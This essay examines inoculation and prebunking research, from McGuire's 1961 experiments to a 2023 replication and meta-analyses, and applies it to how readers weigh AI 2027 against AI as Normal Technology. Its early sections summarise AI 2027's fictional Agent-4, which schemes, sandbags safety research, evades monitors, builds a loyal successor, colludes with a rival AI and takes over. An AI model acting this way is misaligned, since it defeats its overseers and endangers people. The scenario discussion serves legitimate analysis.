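# Inoculation and prebunking applied to rival AI futures

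## Two kinds of AI future and the idea of inoculating a reader

Inoculation theory, from social psychology, holds that people become harder to persuade of an argument if they first meet a weakened version of it along with a refutation. The psychologist William McGuire tested the idea in experiments from 1961, and researchers now apply it mostly to misinformation, by showing people a misleading claim and its flaws before they encounter it elsewhere. The theory is also relevant to how people read about the future of artificial intelligence. Since 2025, informed writers have offered rival accounts of the next few years, and the account a person reads first may change what they make of the second, for better or worse.

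### The takeover scenario

A takeover scenario, as this report uses the term, is a dated, detailed story in which AI systems escape human control. The best-known example is the "race" ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who turned the team's material into readable prose. Alexander described himself as a part-time volunteer in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President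 J. D. Vance.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Strip away the characters and a chain of four claims remains.

The chain starts with AI systems automating AI research. The authors track this with a "progress multiplier": at 1.5, OpenBrain makes in one week the algorithmic progress that would have taken a week and a half without AI help. In the story the multiplier stands at 1.5 in early 2026. A model called Agent-2 raises it to 3 in January 2027, and Agent-3, which codes better than any human, raises it to 4 in March. By June it is 10 and by September, with Agent-4, about 50. Each system helps to build the next, which is why the numbers climb so steeply. (Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the authors' reckoning and extra computing power for the rest, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up progress as a whole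 by about 5.)

Next, the models develop the wrong goals. OpenBrain trains them mainly to succeed at hard tasks, and a little to be honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest, so it rewards both. As a result, Agent-4 cares about research, growth and avoiding shutdown, and treats the company's rules as an obstacle.

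Oversight then fails, though less completely than summaries of the story tend to suggest. The monitors find signs that Agent-4 is scheming. When they add random noise to copies of it, its performance on some safety research improves, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal states flag thoughts of deception. But the probes also raise false alarms, and the evidence stays circumstantial. The overseers therefore cannot prove what they suspect, which is all the plot requires. In a note, the AI Futures Project calls it very plausible that such scheming would escape notice altogether.

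The last factor is competition with DeepCent, which is two months behind. OpenBrain's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead. A joint company and government committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

The story splits here into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials and generals, and in 2029 the American and Chinese systems arrange a peace whose real terms serve only the two systems. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the isolated copies in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It then builds systems that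 reason in plain English, which people can check. A small committee of humans keeps control.

The hopeful and race branches share every event up to the vote, so the hopeful branch doesn't rebut the other. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote the race ending first and report that the hopeful ending was harder to write because they had to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. A reviewer in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of AI takeover, thought only the race ending was realistic.

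### Two kinds of reply

A counter-scenario is a text that answers a takeover scenario with a different account of how AI will develop. The most prominent is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which appeared in the same month as the scenario. In June 2025, Prospect compared the two texts and judged the paper important, though much less hyped.

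A "normal" technology can still have transformative effects. Narayanan's thesis, as summarised in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Berkman Klein Center notice for his talk, is that the effects of advanced AI may be transformative but will unfold slowly. This is because a new capability has to pass through several stages before it has wide consequences, and each stage can be delayed. Narayanan lists these stages in slides on the World Bank's site. First comes a method, such as the large language model, and then a product built on it, such as an AI code editor. Early users try the product, for example by making simple apps for themselves, and only then do people and organisations adapt what they do. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of a debate between Kapoor and Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the restructuring of industries around AI to take decades,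 as it did with electricity and the internet.

This argument disputes the speed of the first step in *AI 2027* and what follows from it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a "fast takeoff", a sudden leap in AI capability. They describe their essay as stating a worldview and do not answer the takeover argument point by point, because they say that would make the essay several times longer.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025), does go point by point, but on a much smaller target, the program of about 300 lines that the AI 2027 team used to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. Titotal is a computational physicist who disclaims expertise in AI. One version of the forecast extrapolates the "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The AI Futures Project cites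 measurements in which this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.

Much of the dispute is about how the curve will continue. If the doubling time stays at four months, the horizon doubles ten times in forty months and grows about a thousandfold. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before (an invented figure, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple), the doublings take 4 months, then 3.6, then 3.24, and the infinite series adds up to 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. By then the curve has passed every finite task length, wherever it started. This kind of "superexponential" assumption can therefore determine the forecast date almost by itself, and titotal found the justification for it inadequate. A sympathetic commentator, in *The practical value of flawed models*, had already set the probability of such growth to roughly zero when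 running the code, because it looked suspicious, but had missed many of the other faults that titotal listed. Lifland released a revised model in June 2025, and titotal accepts that it addressed some of the objections but maintains that most of them still stand.

A reader who accepts all of titotal's critique has good reason to doubt the 2027 date. The critique addresses only the model, so it doesn't cover whether training instils the wrong goals or whether overseers could prove it. It also doesn't describe a rival future, so it is a reply to a takeover scenario but not a counter-scenario.

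### The vaccine analogy

A vaccine contains a weakened or inactive form of a pathogen, which is too weak to cause the disease but strong enough to make the body prepare a defence before it meets the live pathogen. In persuasion, a weakened argument serves as the vaccine, and the full-strength argument, which researchers call the attack message, corresponds to the infection. The weakened argument is supposed to leave readers aware that one of their beliefs is open to attack, with some answers ready.

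Prebunking is inoculation, or just a warning, that people receive before they meet a misleading claim. Debunking is the same sort of correction afterwards. One might prebunk *AI 2027* by telling a newcomer that in a popular story AI research runs fifty times faster by late 2027, and by explaining how much that date depends on the shape of one curve. Debunking it would mean saying the same things to someone who had just finished the story and was still shaken by it.

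The two scenarios can be read in either order. A reader who starts with the counter-scenario meets the takeover scenario with another picture of the future already in mind, and perhaps with objections. A reader who starts with the takeover scenario gets the other picture only after the story has had its effect. This second order could also inoculate the reader, because *AI 2027* contains a short version of an opposing argument and something like a refutation of it. OpenBrain's less worried researchers argue that the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive, and in the race ending they turn out to be wrong.

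Not every counter-scenario is suited to inoculating a reader, either. Under inoculation theory, the reader should get a weakened form of the opposing argument and an answer to it, but Narayanan and Kapoor mostly give reasons for their own view. titotal's critique comes closer, though only for one step in the opposing argument. Only experiments can show how much these differences matter, and no known experiment has randomly assigned the order in which people read two rival AI scenarios. The evidence on order comes from other subjects, such as health and politics, and applying it to AI scenarios needs justification.

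### Resistance, entrenchment and better judgement

If the first text changes how a reader responds to the second, at least three different things could have happened. People who talk loosely of "protecting" readers tend not to distinguish them.

Resistance is how little a belief changes in response to an attack message, whether or not the message is correct. For example, a nurse who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of AI takeover by 2040 might read Narayanan and Kapoor, then *AI 2027*, and end at 6 per cent. A colleague who also starts at 5 per cent but reads only *AI 2027* might end at 15 per cent. The nurse resisted more, but that doesn't show whose estimate is now more accurate.

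Entrenchment is resistance even to arguments that ought to change the reader's mind. A civil servant reads the same essay and is convinced that AI will spread slowly. A year later, somebody shows him careful, independently checked measurements showing that a laboratory's research has sped up several times over and that new products are reaching ordinary firms in weeks. This evidence should count against his view, but he calls it hype and does not look at the method.

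When a reader's judgement improves, sound arguments move her more than unsound ones do. For example, an engineer reads titotal's critique and then the scenario. She heavily discounts the scenario's date because she knows what the curve assumes. She considers the passage about honesty and training fairly, since the critique didn't address it, and decides it has some force. She finishes more worried than she began, though about a later decade, so she would score badly on a simple measure of resistance to persuasion.

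The engineer's case shows why an experiment needs more than one attack message. Suppose an unprepared reader shifts by ten points after any persuasive argument, sound or unsound, and an entrenched reader shifts by two points after either. A discerning reader shifts by ten after a sound argument and by two after an unsound one. If the experiment contains only an unsound argument, the entrenched and discerning readers both shift by two, and the treatment looks equally successful in both.

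In research on misinformation, this gap does limited harm because the experimenters choose an attack message they know is false, such as a claim that a safe vaccine causes some disease. Readers should not change their minds in response to such a message, so more resistance is better.

Neither AI future has an established answer to check it against. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* reports that Lifland, in his debate with Kapoor, conceded that Kapoor's slower prediction was plausible but kept his own view. The AI Futures Project never claimed that the year in *AI 2027* was settled. It explains that 2027 was its modal year, the single most likely one, and that its medians were somewhat later. In July 2025 it pushed back the median of its coding forecast by a year and a half, and that December it corrected a mistake in a published graph. Parts of the text can be plainly wrong, and it is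 fair to warn readers about them, but the larger question remains open. The slow-diffusion account is also a forecast and could fail too. Some of the dated predictions in *AI 2027* have already come due, and people have begun to grade them, but its claims about takeover concern events years away.

The detail in a scenario creates a further difficulty for prebunking. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that a detailed hypothesis can be worth working through even when it is unlikely. Every added detail lowers the odds that the whole story happens as written. A reader can therefore be right that events will not follow *AI 2027*, and also right to finish it thinking some kind of AI takeover is more probable than they had thought before. A prebunk that taught people to reject the story because its plot is improbable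 would be correct about the plot but would make it harder for them to reach the second conclusion.

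## How a weakened argument builds resistance

McGuire's theory begins with cultural truisms, his term for beliefs that nearly everyone shares and has never heard challenged. He thought these beliefs go unchallenged because people protect what they believe mainly by avoiding opposing arguments. People who hold a truism are very sure of it but have had no practice in defending it. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, compared them to a person raised in a germ-free environment, who is healthy until the first serious infection.

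Some readers may still hold beliefs about AI that they have never seen challenged. Someone who has never thought about the subject may take it for granted that people can always switch a computer off. For that reader, *AI 2027* would be a strong first attack on the belief.

### From the first challenge to the attack

One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. Imagine a student who agrees, as students at the time overwhelmingly did, and has never needed a reason to.

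A person reads a refutational defence, a text that states arguments against their belief and answers them. McGuire's version opened by calling the belief obviously true, but added that people occasionally heard misguided attacks on it, such as the claim that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities. It then answered that objection in detail.

According to the theory, this has two effects on her. One is threat, which here means her sense that a belief she holds can be attacked. *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory* (Compton, 2021) describes two ways a text can provoke it. The writer can warn her outright that people will try to change her mind and that their arguments may be strong. Or the writer can just mention an opposing argument, since learning that one exists may be unsettling enough.

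The other effect is practice in answering objections. She now has a reply to the point about swamped facilities and has seen how a reply is put together. In the original version of the theory, she then thinks of further objections on her own and works out replies to them. There is some evidence for this. Compton cites studies in which inoculation led people to think more about the issue, and others in which they talked about it more with others.

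The student then reads the attack message, a full-strength essay against yearly check-ups. She has an answer ready and a motive for using it, so her belief should fall less than it would have otherwise. The first challenge has to be strong enough to worry her but too weak to convince her, and the refutation keeps it weak.

A supportive defence gives reasons for the belief, for example that regular check-ups catch illnesses early, and mentions no opposing argument. McGuire expected it to do little to protect a truism. A student who thinks her belief is invulnerable has no reason to study arguments for it and will feel that the writer is stating the obvious.

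The vaccine comparison makes all this sound more certain than it is. A healthy body produces antibodies automatically when it meets a virus, but Compton concedes that readers won't necessarily produce refutations. Feng (2025) argues that McGuire based the analogy on a general understanding of how vaccination works, since much of the detailed immunology came later. Researchers could therefore use the analogy to decide what to test, but they need experiments to support the theory.

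### Four health truisms

McGuire's experiment in *Sociometry* had 168 participants, all introductory psychology students at the University of Illinois. Besides the yearly visit to the doctor, he used three truisms: everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, penicillin has almost without exception greatly benefited mankind, and everyone should brush their teeth after every meal if possible. Students rated four statements about each belief on a 15-point scale, where 15 meant full agreement.

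The participants didn't know that the study was about persuasion. McGuire told them he was developing a test of analytic thinking for choosing senior government staff. They had five minutes for each text and had to underline the crucial clause in every paragraph. The underlining disguised the purpose of the texts and made sure that the participants read them.

Each text was about 600 words long. A refutational defence rebutted two arguments against the belief, and a supportive defence developed two arguments for it. An attack message developed two arguments against the belief at full strength, with the claim that modern research was beginning to cast doubt on it. McGuire wrote two versions of each text, using different arguments. A student who had just read why check-ups would not overload medical facilities could therefore be given an attack arguing at length that they would, or one with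 new arguments, such as that yearly visits would encourage hypochondria.

He also varied whether the defence came before the attack, which he called immunization, or after it, which he called restoration. These are close to what we now call prebunking and debunking. Each student went through four conditions, one for each belief. For comparison, some beliefs were attacked but not defended, some were defended but not attacked, and some were neither.

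Beliefs that McGuire neither attacked nor defended averaged 12.44. Those attacked without a defence averaged 9.94, so the attack lowered belief by 2.50 points. The share of that loss a defence prevented is the average belief after both the defence and the attack, minus 9.94, divided by 2.50. For a refutational defence followed by an attack with the same arguments, this is (12.16 − 9.94) ÷ 2.50, or about 89 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for each kind of defence.

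| Defence | Arguments in the attack | Belief, defence first | Share of damage prevented | Belief, attack first | Share of damage repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refutational | Same as refuted | 12.16 | 89% | 12.31 | 95% |
| Refutational | Novel | 9.96 | 1% | 9.62 | none |
| Supportive | Novel | 10.54 | 24% | 10.42 | 19% |
| Both | Same as refuted | 11.51 | 63% | 12.19 | 90% |
| Both | Novel | 11.25 | 52% | 11.66 | 69% |

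The refutational defence protected the belief almost completely against the arguments it had answered but gave no protection against others. The 24 per cent for the supportive defence could have been chance, because the groups were small (between 24 and 96 cases for each average) and the modest gain was not statistically significant.

The best support for McGuire's theory comes from the students who read both kinds of defence. The refutational text alone prevented 1 per cent of the damage from novel arguments, and the supportive text alone prevented 24 per cent. If the two worked separately, together they should have prevented about 25 per cent, but they prevented 52. McGuire's explanation was that the refutation shook the students' confidence enough to make them take the supportive text seriously, and the supportive text then gave them material to use against arguments nobody had prepared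 them for. This fits the results well, but some of the gain may have come simply from the extra reading, since these students read two defensive texts where the others read one, and no group read two supportive texts.

McGuire predicted that if a shock makes people use a defence, the supportive text would work better after the refutational one than before it, and any defence would work better after an attack, because the attack is the biggest shock. Neither pattern appeared. Among students who read both defences, belief was somewhat higher when the attack came first (11.93 against 11.40), but a difference of that size would turn up by chance about 13 times in 100. McGuire suspected that order hardly matters when the texts are minutes apart. He also saw that a longer interval would make it harder to distinguish a real advantage of coming second from people's tendency to give extra weight to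 what they read last.

This part of the experiment comes closest to testing which AI scenario to read first. It found no effect in a single two-hour session, which is weak evidence that the order doesn't matter.

The short session may also explain why the refutational defence was useless against novel arguments. In two earlier experiments, with gaps of two days and a week between defence and attack, McGuire had found that refutation helped against arguments it hadn't covered. He guessed that people who have never defended a truism need time to collect reasons for it, so this broader protection would grow for a while and then fade as their motivation to collect reasons wore off.

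### Why agreement is a poor measure of resistance

The results from students who read a defence and then faced no attack matter for anyone who wants to judge a counter-scenario by asking its readers what they think of it.

Among these students, only the supportive text raised belief significantly, from an average of 12.44 to 13.48. The refutational text produced no increase. McGuire's table gives the average after the refutational text as 11.30, a fall of more than a point, but this is probably a misprint for 12.30. His overall average for the four defences requires the higher number, although another average in the same table fits the lower one. After an attack, however, students who had read only supportive arguments averaged 10.54, well below the 12.16 of those who had read a refutation of the arguments they then faced.

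The text that left students most convinced on the first questionnaire also left them among the least prepared to resist an attack on their beliefs, so a researcher who stopped there would have picked the wrong text. The scale exaggerates the problem a little, as McGuire acknowledged, because beliefs that start at 12.44 out of 15 have little room to rise.

*AI as Normal Technology* is mostly a supportive text in this sense. If a poll found that people who had just finished the essay strongly agreed with it, that would show that the essay is persuasive, but not how much of that agreement would remain after they read *AI 2027*. McGuire's results don't settle the question, because few people regard any view of AI's future as a truism, and he doubted that his results would carry over to beliefs people know are controversial.

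The experiment also had no measure of success other than high resistance. Afterwards, McGuire told the students that he had written the texts purely as propaganda, without necessarily respecting the evidence or expert opinion, and that they should not believe a view because one of his texts had argued for it. Whether a belief deserves protecting can also change with time. Some sixty years later, Dutch researchers asked 56 students about McGuire's truisms. Average belief in them ranged from 6.25 to 11.73 on the same 15-point scale, where 7 to 9 means "uncertain". Students in 1961 could therefore have been inoculated very effectively against attacks on a belief that later students doubt.

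### The 2023 replication

Those Dutch students were taking part in a pilot for a replication of the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire published with Demetrios Papageorgis, also in 1961. They compared refutational defences, supportive defences and no defence on four truisms, with a few days between the defence and the attack. Beliefs fell least among the students who had read refutations. But the paper reported too few statistics for anyone to calculate exactly how large the effect was, and nobody directly repeated the experiment for six decades.

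Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) repeated McGuire's experiment in *Sixty Years Later*, after registering their hypotheses and methods. McGuire had deposited his materials with a documentation service, so they could reuse some of his original texts. They kept one old truism, about the benefits of antibiotics, and added a new one, that investing in education is very important. Each student read either refutational texts on both topics, supportive texts on both, or nothing, and then rated their beliefs. Two to seven days later, the students read strong attacks on both beliefs and rated them again. The researchers measured resistance by how much the ratings dropped.

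| Group | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoculated | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |
| Supportive text | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| No text | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |

Inoculation reduced the drop by 0.82 points, or a little over a third, compared with no text. The supportive text did not reduce it. As in McGuire's *Sociometry* experiment, the supportive text left students with the highest belief before the attack, but in this study that advantage had almost disappeared afterwards.

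The study's measure of resistance, the drop in belief after an attack, somewhat favours inoculation. Inoculated students were already 0.47 points below the supportive group before the attack, and they finished 0.54 points above it. So nearly half of the one-point difference between the two drops existed before the attack. Fransen and colleagues see this as a reason to measure belief twice, since a single rating at the end would mix the defence's direct effect on belief with the resistance it created. A sceptic could answer that a refutational text lowers belief a little in advance by telling students about objections they hadn't heard, so the attack then has less effect. Both points are reasonable, but the inoculated students also had the highest beliefs at the end, by 0.60 points over those who read nothing, and a lower starting point cannot explain that.

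On education, belief fell by 1.74 points in the inoculated group and by 3.04 in the group that read nothing, a clear difference. On antibiotics, the drops were 1.06 and 1.40, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the replication fell short on the one truism it shared with the original work. Inoculation still beat the supportive text on antibiotics, but largely because students who had read the supportive text started with stronger belief. The researchers suggest that sixty-year-old texts about antibiotics may have lost credibility. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the data.

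The analysis also included only 679 of the 1,331 students who started. The researchers removed 207 who had taken part more than once and 188 whose belief in one or both truisms was below 10. Another 92 did not finish the first session or left no email address, 148 never came back for the second, and 17 came back outside the two-to-seven-day window. The researchers had planned for 326 students in each group, but the final groups had between 212 and 234.

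The exclusion of students with low beliefs matters most, because students rated their beliefs after reading the defence. If a refutational text pushed some students' ratings below 10, the study removed the people on whom inoculation had backfired. The three groups were roughly equal in size, which suggests that the exclusions did not fall heavily on one of them. The exclusion is still a weakness in a study that otherwise improves a good deal on its model.

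### The average effect across many studies

*A Meta-analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010) is the usual reference for how well inoculation works in general, which a single replication with two topics can't show. In it, John Banas and Stephen Rains (later a co-author of the replication) pooled the results of earlier experiments. They measured effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Inoculation had an effect of d = 0.43 compared with no treatment and 0.22 compared with supportive messages.

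If scores follow the usual bell curve, a d of 0.43 means the average inoculated person resists an attack better than about two-thirds of untreated people. A d of 0.22 means the average inoculated person does better than about 59 per cent of those who read a supportive message. These effects are real but fall far short of immunity. In the replication, a single essay still lowered inoculated students' belief by more than a point.

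Banas and Rains had to leave McGuire's own experiments out of these averages because the papers did not report enough statistics. The meta-analysis therefore supports the basic claim independently, using studies by other researchers, often on topics more contested than toothbrushing. The replication found an effect of about d = 0.42 compared with no treatment, almost exactly the pooled value. Fransen and colleagues put the effect in the original 1961 experiment at about twice that, so early readers of McGuire would have expected too large an effect.

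Supportive messages did better in the meta-analysis than in McGuire's laboratory. Inoculation beat no treatment by 0.43 but supportive messages by only 0.22, so supportive messages presumably provide some protection of their own. How much is uncertain, because only about half of the studies included a supportive message and the two averages come from different sets of experiments. Many studies also measured attitudes only once, after the attack. In those studies, a text that simply raised belief by half a point would look the same as one that made belief harder to shift.

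The pooled figures suggest that a text which states and answers the takeover argument would prepare readers for *AI 2027* slightly better than one which only describes slow diffusion. However, these results may not carry over to AI forecasts.

### The problem with threat

Banas and Rains also found that messages provoking more threat did not produce more resistance, a result no one would have expected from McGuire's theory.

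Threat, the realisation that a belief is vulnerable, is what makes inoculation more than a lesson in rebuttal. Michael Pfau, who led much of the later research, called it "the most distinguishing feature of inoculation", and he and Compton wrote that inoculation was impossible without it. In McGuire's account, threat is the reason a reader defends her belief. The more vulnerable the belief seems to her, the harder she should defend it and the more she should resist, at least up to the point where she gives up. But researchers did not measure threat consistently until the late 1980s, and when Banas and Rains combined the measurements, they did not find that greater threat went with greater resistance.

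A simpler account leaves out threat. Perhaps a refutational defence gives readers answers to particular arguments, which they use when those arguments come up. This fits McGuire's figures of 89 per cent against the same arguments and 1 per cent against novel ones. It explains less well why, for students who read both defences, the refutational text made the supportive one more useful against arguments that neither had mentioned, or why protection spread to novel arguments after a few days in earlier experiments. But the threat account predicted that order would matter, and it did not. McGuire's data don't decide between the two accounts, and in the *Sociometry* experiment he inferred threat from the pattern of beliefs rather than measuring it.

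Compton sets out several replies from defenders of the theory. One is that threat works as a threshold: a reader needs enough of it to start defending her belief, but once she has started, more makes no difference. This fits the finding, and we have some independent reason to take it seriously. In decades of experiments, inoculation messages have never produced more than moderate threat, and if nearly all of them fell within a narrow band, a real relationship could be hard to see. When Pfau and colleagues tried to raise threat with a more alarming warning, readers did not report feeling more threatened. But nobody can properly test the threshold idea until someone says where the threshold lies, because without that it could fit almost any result in which the inoculated group felt some threat and showed some resistance.

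Another reply is that researchers measured the wrong thing. The standard questionnaire, which dates from 1978, seems to measure fear, but a person might be frightened without wanting to defend a belief, or the reverse. In 2017 Banas, this time with Adam Richards, proposed separating the fearful reaction, which they called apprehensive threat, from the urge to defend, which they called motivational threat. They found that motivational threat behaved more as the theory predicts. Inoculation messages seem to produce both. If Banas and Richards are right, the null result in the meta-analysis is about fear and does not refute McGuire's idea. I find this reply more promising because it makes a testable prediction that, across many studies, resistance should rise with motivational threat even though it does not rise with fear. One favourable study of a new questionnaire is not enough to confirm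 that prediction.

Compton and Pfau have also suggested that threat acts indirectly by making the issue seem more important to readers, who then put more effort into it. If so, threat could contribute to resistance even in studies with no direct link between the two.

Evidence from outside inoculation research gives the idea of threat some support, though it is uneven. If motivation matters, a warning alone should produce some resistance, even though it gives people no refutations to use. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, cite a review of 12 studies in which people who were warned before a message were less persuaded by it than people who were not. They also note that other researchers had found the effects of warnings to vary widely, with some warnings making people more open to persuasion.

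Warnings also matter within inoculation messages. In *Untangling Threat during Inoculation-Conferred Resistance to Influence* (2012), Compton and Ivanov measured the threat each part of a message produced. The explicit warning and the refuted arguments both produced some, but most seemed to come from the warning. McGuire had assumed that meeting a counterargument would be threatening enough. If Compton and Ivanov are right, the part of the message that alarms readers is largely separate from the part that informs them, so a writer can alarm readers without informing them. A writer introducing *AI 2027* could warn readers that a gripping story is about to work on their fears, and a writer introducing Narayanan and Kapoor could warn them that soothing experts are about to talk them out of a real danger. Either warning might make readers harder to persuade, though neither gives a reason to think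 the text that follows is wrong.

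## Which arguments and stories the resistance covers

A writer who prepares readers for *AI 2027* cannot answer every argument for AI takeover, because new scenarios, interviews and papers will bring more. The value of the text therefore depends partly on whether answering one argument also protects readers against others. In McGuire's two-hour session it did not, but experiments with a longer gap between the defence and the attack had a different result.

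### Arguments that the defence never mentioned

In 1961, Papageorgis and McGuire tested whether refuting some arguments against a belief would also protect it against different ones. Their abstract, quoted in the Center for Public Interest Communications' *Inoculation and Prebunking* (2021), reports that strong attacks greatly damaged undefended beliefs and that reading refutations beforehand "substantially reduced" the damage. McGuire later described the protection against new arguments as highly significant, though smaller than that against arguments the students had already seen refuted.

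*Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a master's thesis that reviews the early experiments, gives figures for a test of this kind with a week between defence and attack. (Vinson credits McGuire alone, but the design looks like that of the joint experiment.) Beliefs that were not attacked averaged 13.23 on the 15-point scale, and those attacked without a defence averaged 5.73, which is 7.50 points lower. Among students who had read refutations of arguments other than those in the attack, the average was 8.70. These refutations therefore prevented about 40 per cent of the loss, or (8.70 − 5.73) ÷ 7.50. In the single session, the same calculation gave 1 per cent. Students who had read refutations of the arguments used in the attack did not do significantly better than those who had read refutations of other arguments.

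A week's delay broadened the protection, but it was still partial. The defended students scored 8.70, four and a half points below the level without an attack and within the range that Fransen and colleagues label "uncertain".

In 1962 McGuire tested his idea that people need time to collect reasons. He did this by varying the gap between the defence and the attack. According to Vinson, protection against new arguments was stronger after two days than immediately after the defence, as McGuire had predicted. In another of his experiments that supports the idea, some students read refutations, while others saw a one-sentence argument against the truism and had to write their own reply. Reading protected students better when the attack repeated the same arguments, but writing worked better against new ones. McGuire reasoned that students who had to find their own answers would be more motivated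 to keep looking.

But the one-week experiment also suggests another explanation, which is that seeing some arguments refuted may have made the students think less of other arguments on the same side. Students who had read no defence rated the attack's credibility at 53.69 out of 70, compared with 45.20 among those who had read refutations of the same arguments. Refutations of different arguments lowered the rating by a similar amount. The evidence that students had gone away and collected reasons was much weaker. Those who had read refutations listed a few more replies to the attack than those who had read no defence, but the difference could easily have been chance. Their replies were also rated only slightly better, at 3.19 out of 5 against 3.01, by schoolteachers with no training in the task.

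Which explanation is right matters for readers' judgement. A reader who has found good reasons of her own can weigh them against a new argument, while one who has only learned to expect weak arguments from one side discounts the new argument without having seen it answered. Someone who reads titotal's critique of the timeline model in *AI 2027* may come to distrust the AI Futures Project in general, and so distrust the passage about training and honesty, which titotal did not examine. A little of that distrust is reasonable, because mistakes in one part of a work are some evidence of how carefully the rest was done, but it shouldn't settle whether the passage is right.

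Later research supports the idea of broader protection. A meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found that refutations protect against arguments they never mention as well as those they do. *Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) reports the most demanding later test, in which researchers attacked beliefs that the defence had not discussed. Some of the 118 participants read an inoculation message on one topic and then faced attacks on their attitudes to three related topics. The inoculated participants felt more threat, argued back more and changed their attitudes less. The researchers claimed only "some evidence" of this cross-protection and attributed it mainly to arguing back. In a similar experiment with 120 young adults, a message that prepared them for pressure to have unprotected sex also helped them resist pressure to binge drink.

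Both samples were small. If the effect is real and extends to AI, a text that answers the takeover argument could also make readers slower to accept warnings about AI-assisted fraud or AI-designed pathogens. These are separate dangers that the text gives no reason to doubt.

### Four claims and two replies

The takeover story in *AI 2027* depends on four claims, and the best-known replies deal with them very unevenly. For inoculation purposes, a text refutes a claim if it states the claim and gives reasons against it, whether or not the reasons are good. It contradicts a claim if it asserts something incompatible without answering the case for the claim.

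| Claim in the takeover story | *AI as Normal Technology* | titotal's critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems speed up AI research enormously | Mostly contradicts it | Refutes the forecast behind the date |
| Training gives the systems the wrong goals | Contradicts it | Leaves it alone |
| Overseers cannot prove what they suspect | Contradicts it | Leaves it alone |
| Competition with China prevents a pause | Contradicts it in part | Leaves it alone |

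Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to refuting the first claim, because they explicitly reject the idea of a fast takeoff. But much of their case concerns how slowly organisations adopt new tools, while the acceleration in *AI 2027* happens inside OpenBrain, which uses its own models as soon as they work. Learning why hospitals and law firms change slowly doesn't prepare a reader to answer the claim that an AI company could change quickly. titotal partly answers that claim by questioning the curve used to calculate the date.

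Narayanan and Kapoor discuss AI systems that deceive their developers, but they treat deception as an engineering problem to work on during development and deployment. They also expect people to keep control through methods such as monitoring and limits on what a system can access. Both positions conflict with the takeover story, but neither resolves its specific difficulty, which is that training rewards answers that only look honest just as it rewards honest ones. To address races, they rely largely on regulation of particular industries, but the committee in the story fears a foreign rival, which no American regulator controls.

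Someone who read both replies would therefore have a prepared answer to part of one of the four claims, and expectations that conflict with the rest.

The value of that one answer depends on how the claims are related. McGuire's arguments against yearly check-ups were independent of each other. Showing that clinics could handle the extra visits did not show that patients wouldn't become hypochondriacs. The takeover claims form a chain, so if one fails, the ending no longer follows. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader gives the first claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each of the three later claims 50 per cent if the ones before it hold. She should then put takeover by this route at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. If a critique halves her confidence in the first claim, the total also halves, to about 3 per cent, even though she has learned nothing about the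 other three.

That reasoning is sound, but an experimenter who measured only her final belief could mistake it for blanket resistance to arguments nobody had answered. It also works only if the critique counts against the claim itself, and titotal's critique counts mainly against the date. A reader who moves the acceleration from 2027 to 2040 should sharply lower her probability of a takeover by 2030, but she may have little reason to lower her probability of an eventual one.

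### Describing a different future

A counter-scenario might run from 2027 to 2035. In it, hospitals spend four years testing a diagnostic system, a union negotiates over who may use it, and an accident leads to stricter rules. The writer has thought about each step and dates it as carefully as the AI 2027 team did, but never mentions runaway research, scheming or a race with China.

This text is a supportive defence for a reader who already believes that people will stay in control of AI. It makes her belief vivid but does not mention that anyone disputes it, and she may not recognise the text as a response to another view.

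Supportive texts produced what McGuire, according to Vinson, called the "paper tiger" effect. In the first inoculation experiment, which Fransen and colleagues repeated, these texts raised belief from 12.62 to about 14.3 out of 15, higher than refutations did. After the attack, those beliefs fell to 7.39, barely above the 6.64 for beliefs with no defence. Beliefs defended with refutations ended just above 10.

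However, McGuire predicted that supportive texts would work better for openly controversial beliefs. A person who knows that others disagree with her has a motive to take in supporting arguments, and might avoid refutations because they remind her how strong the other side is.

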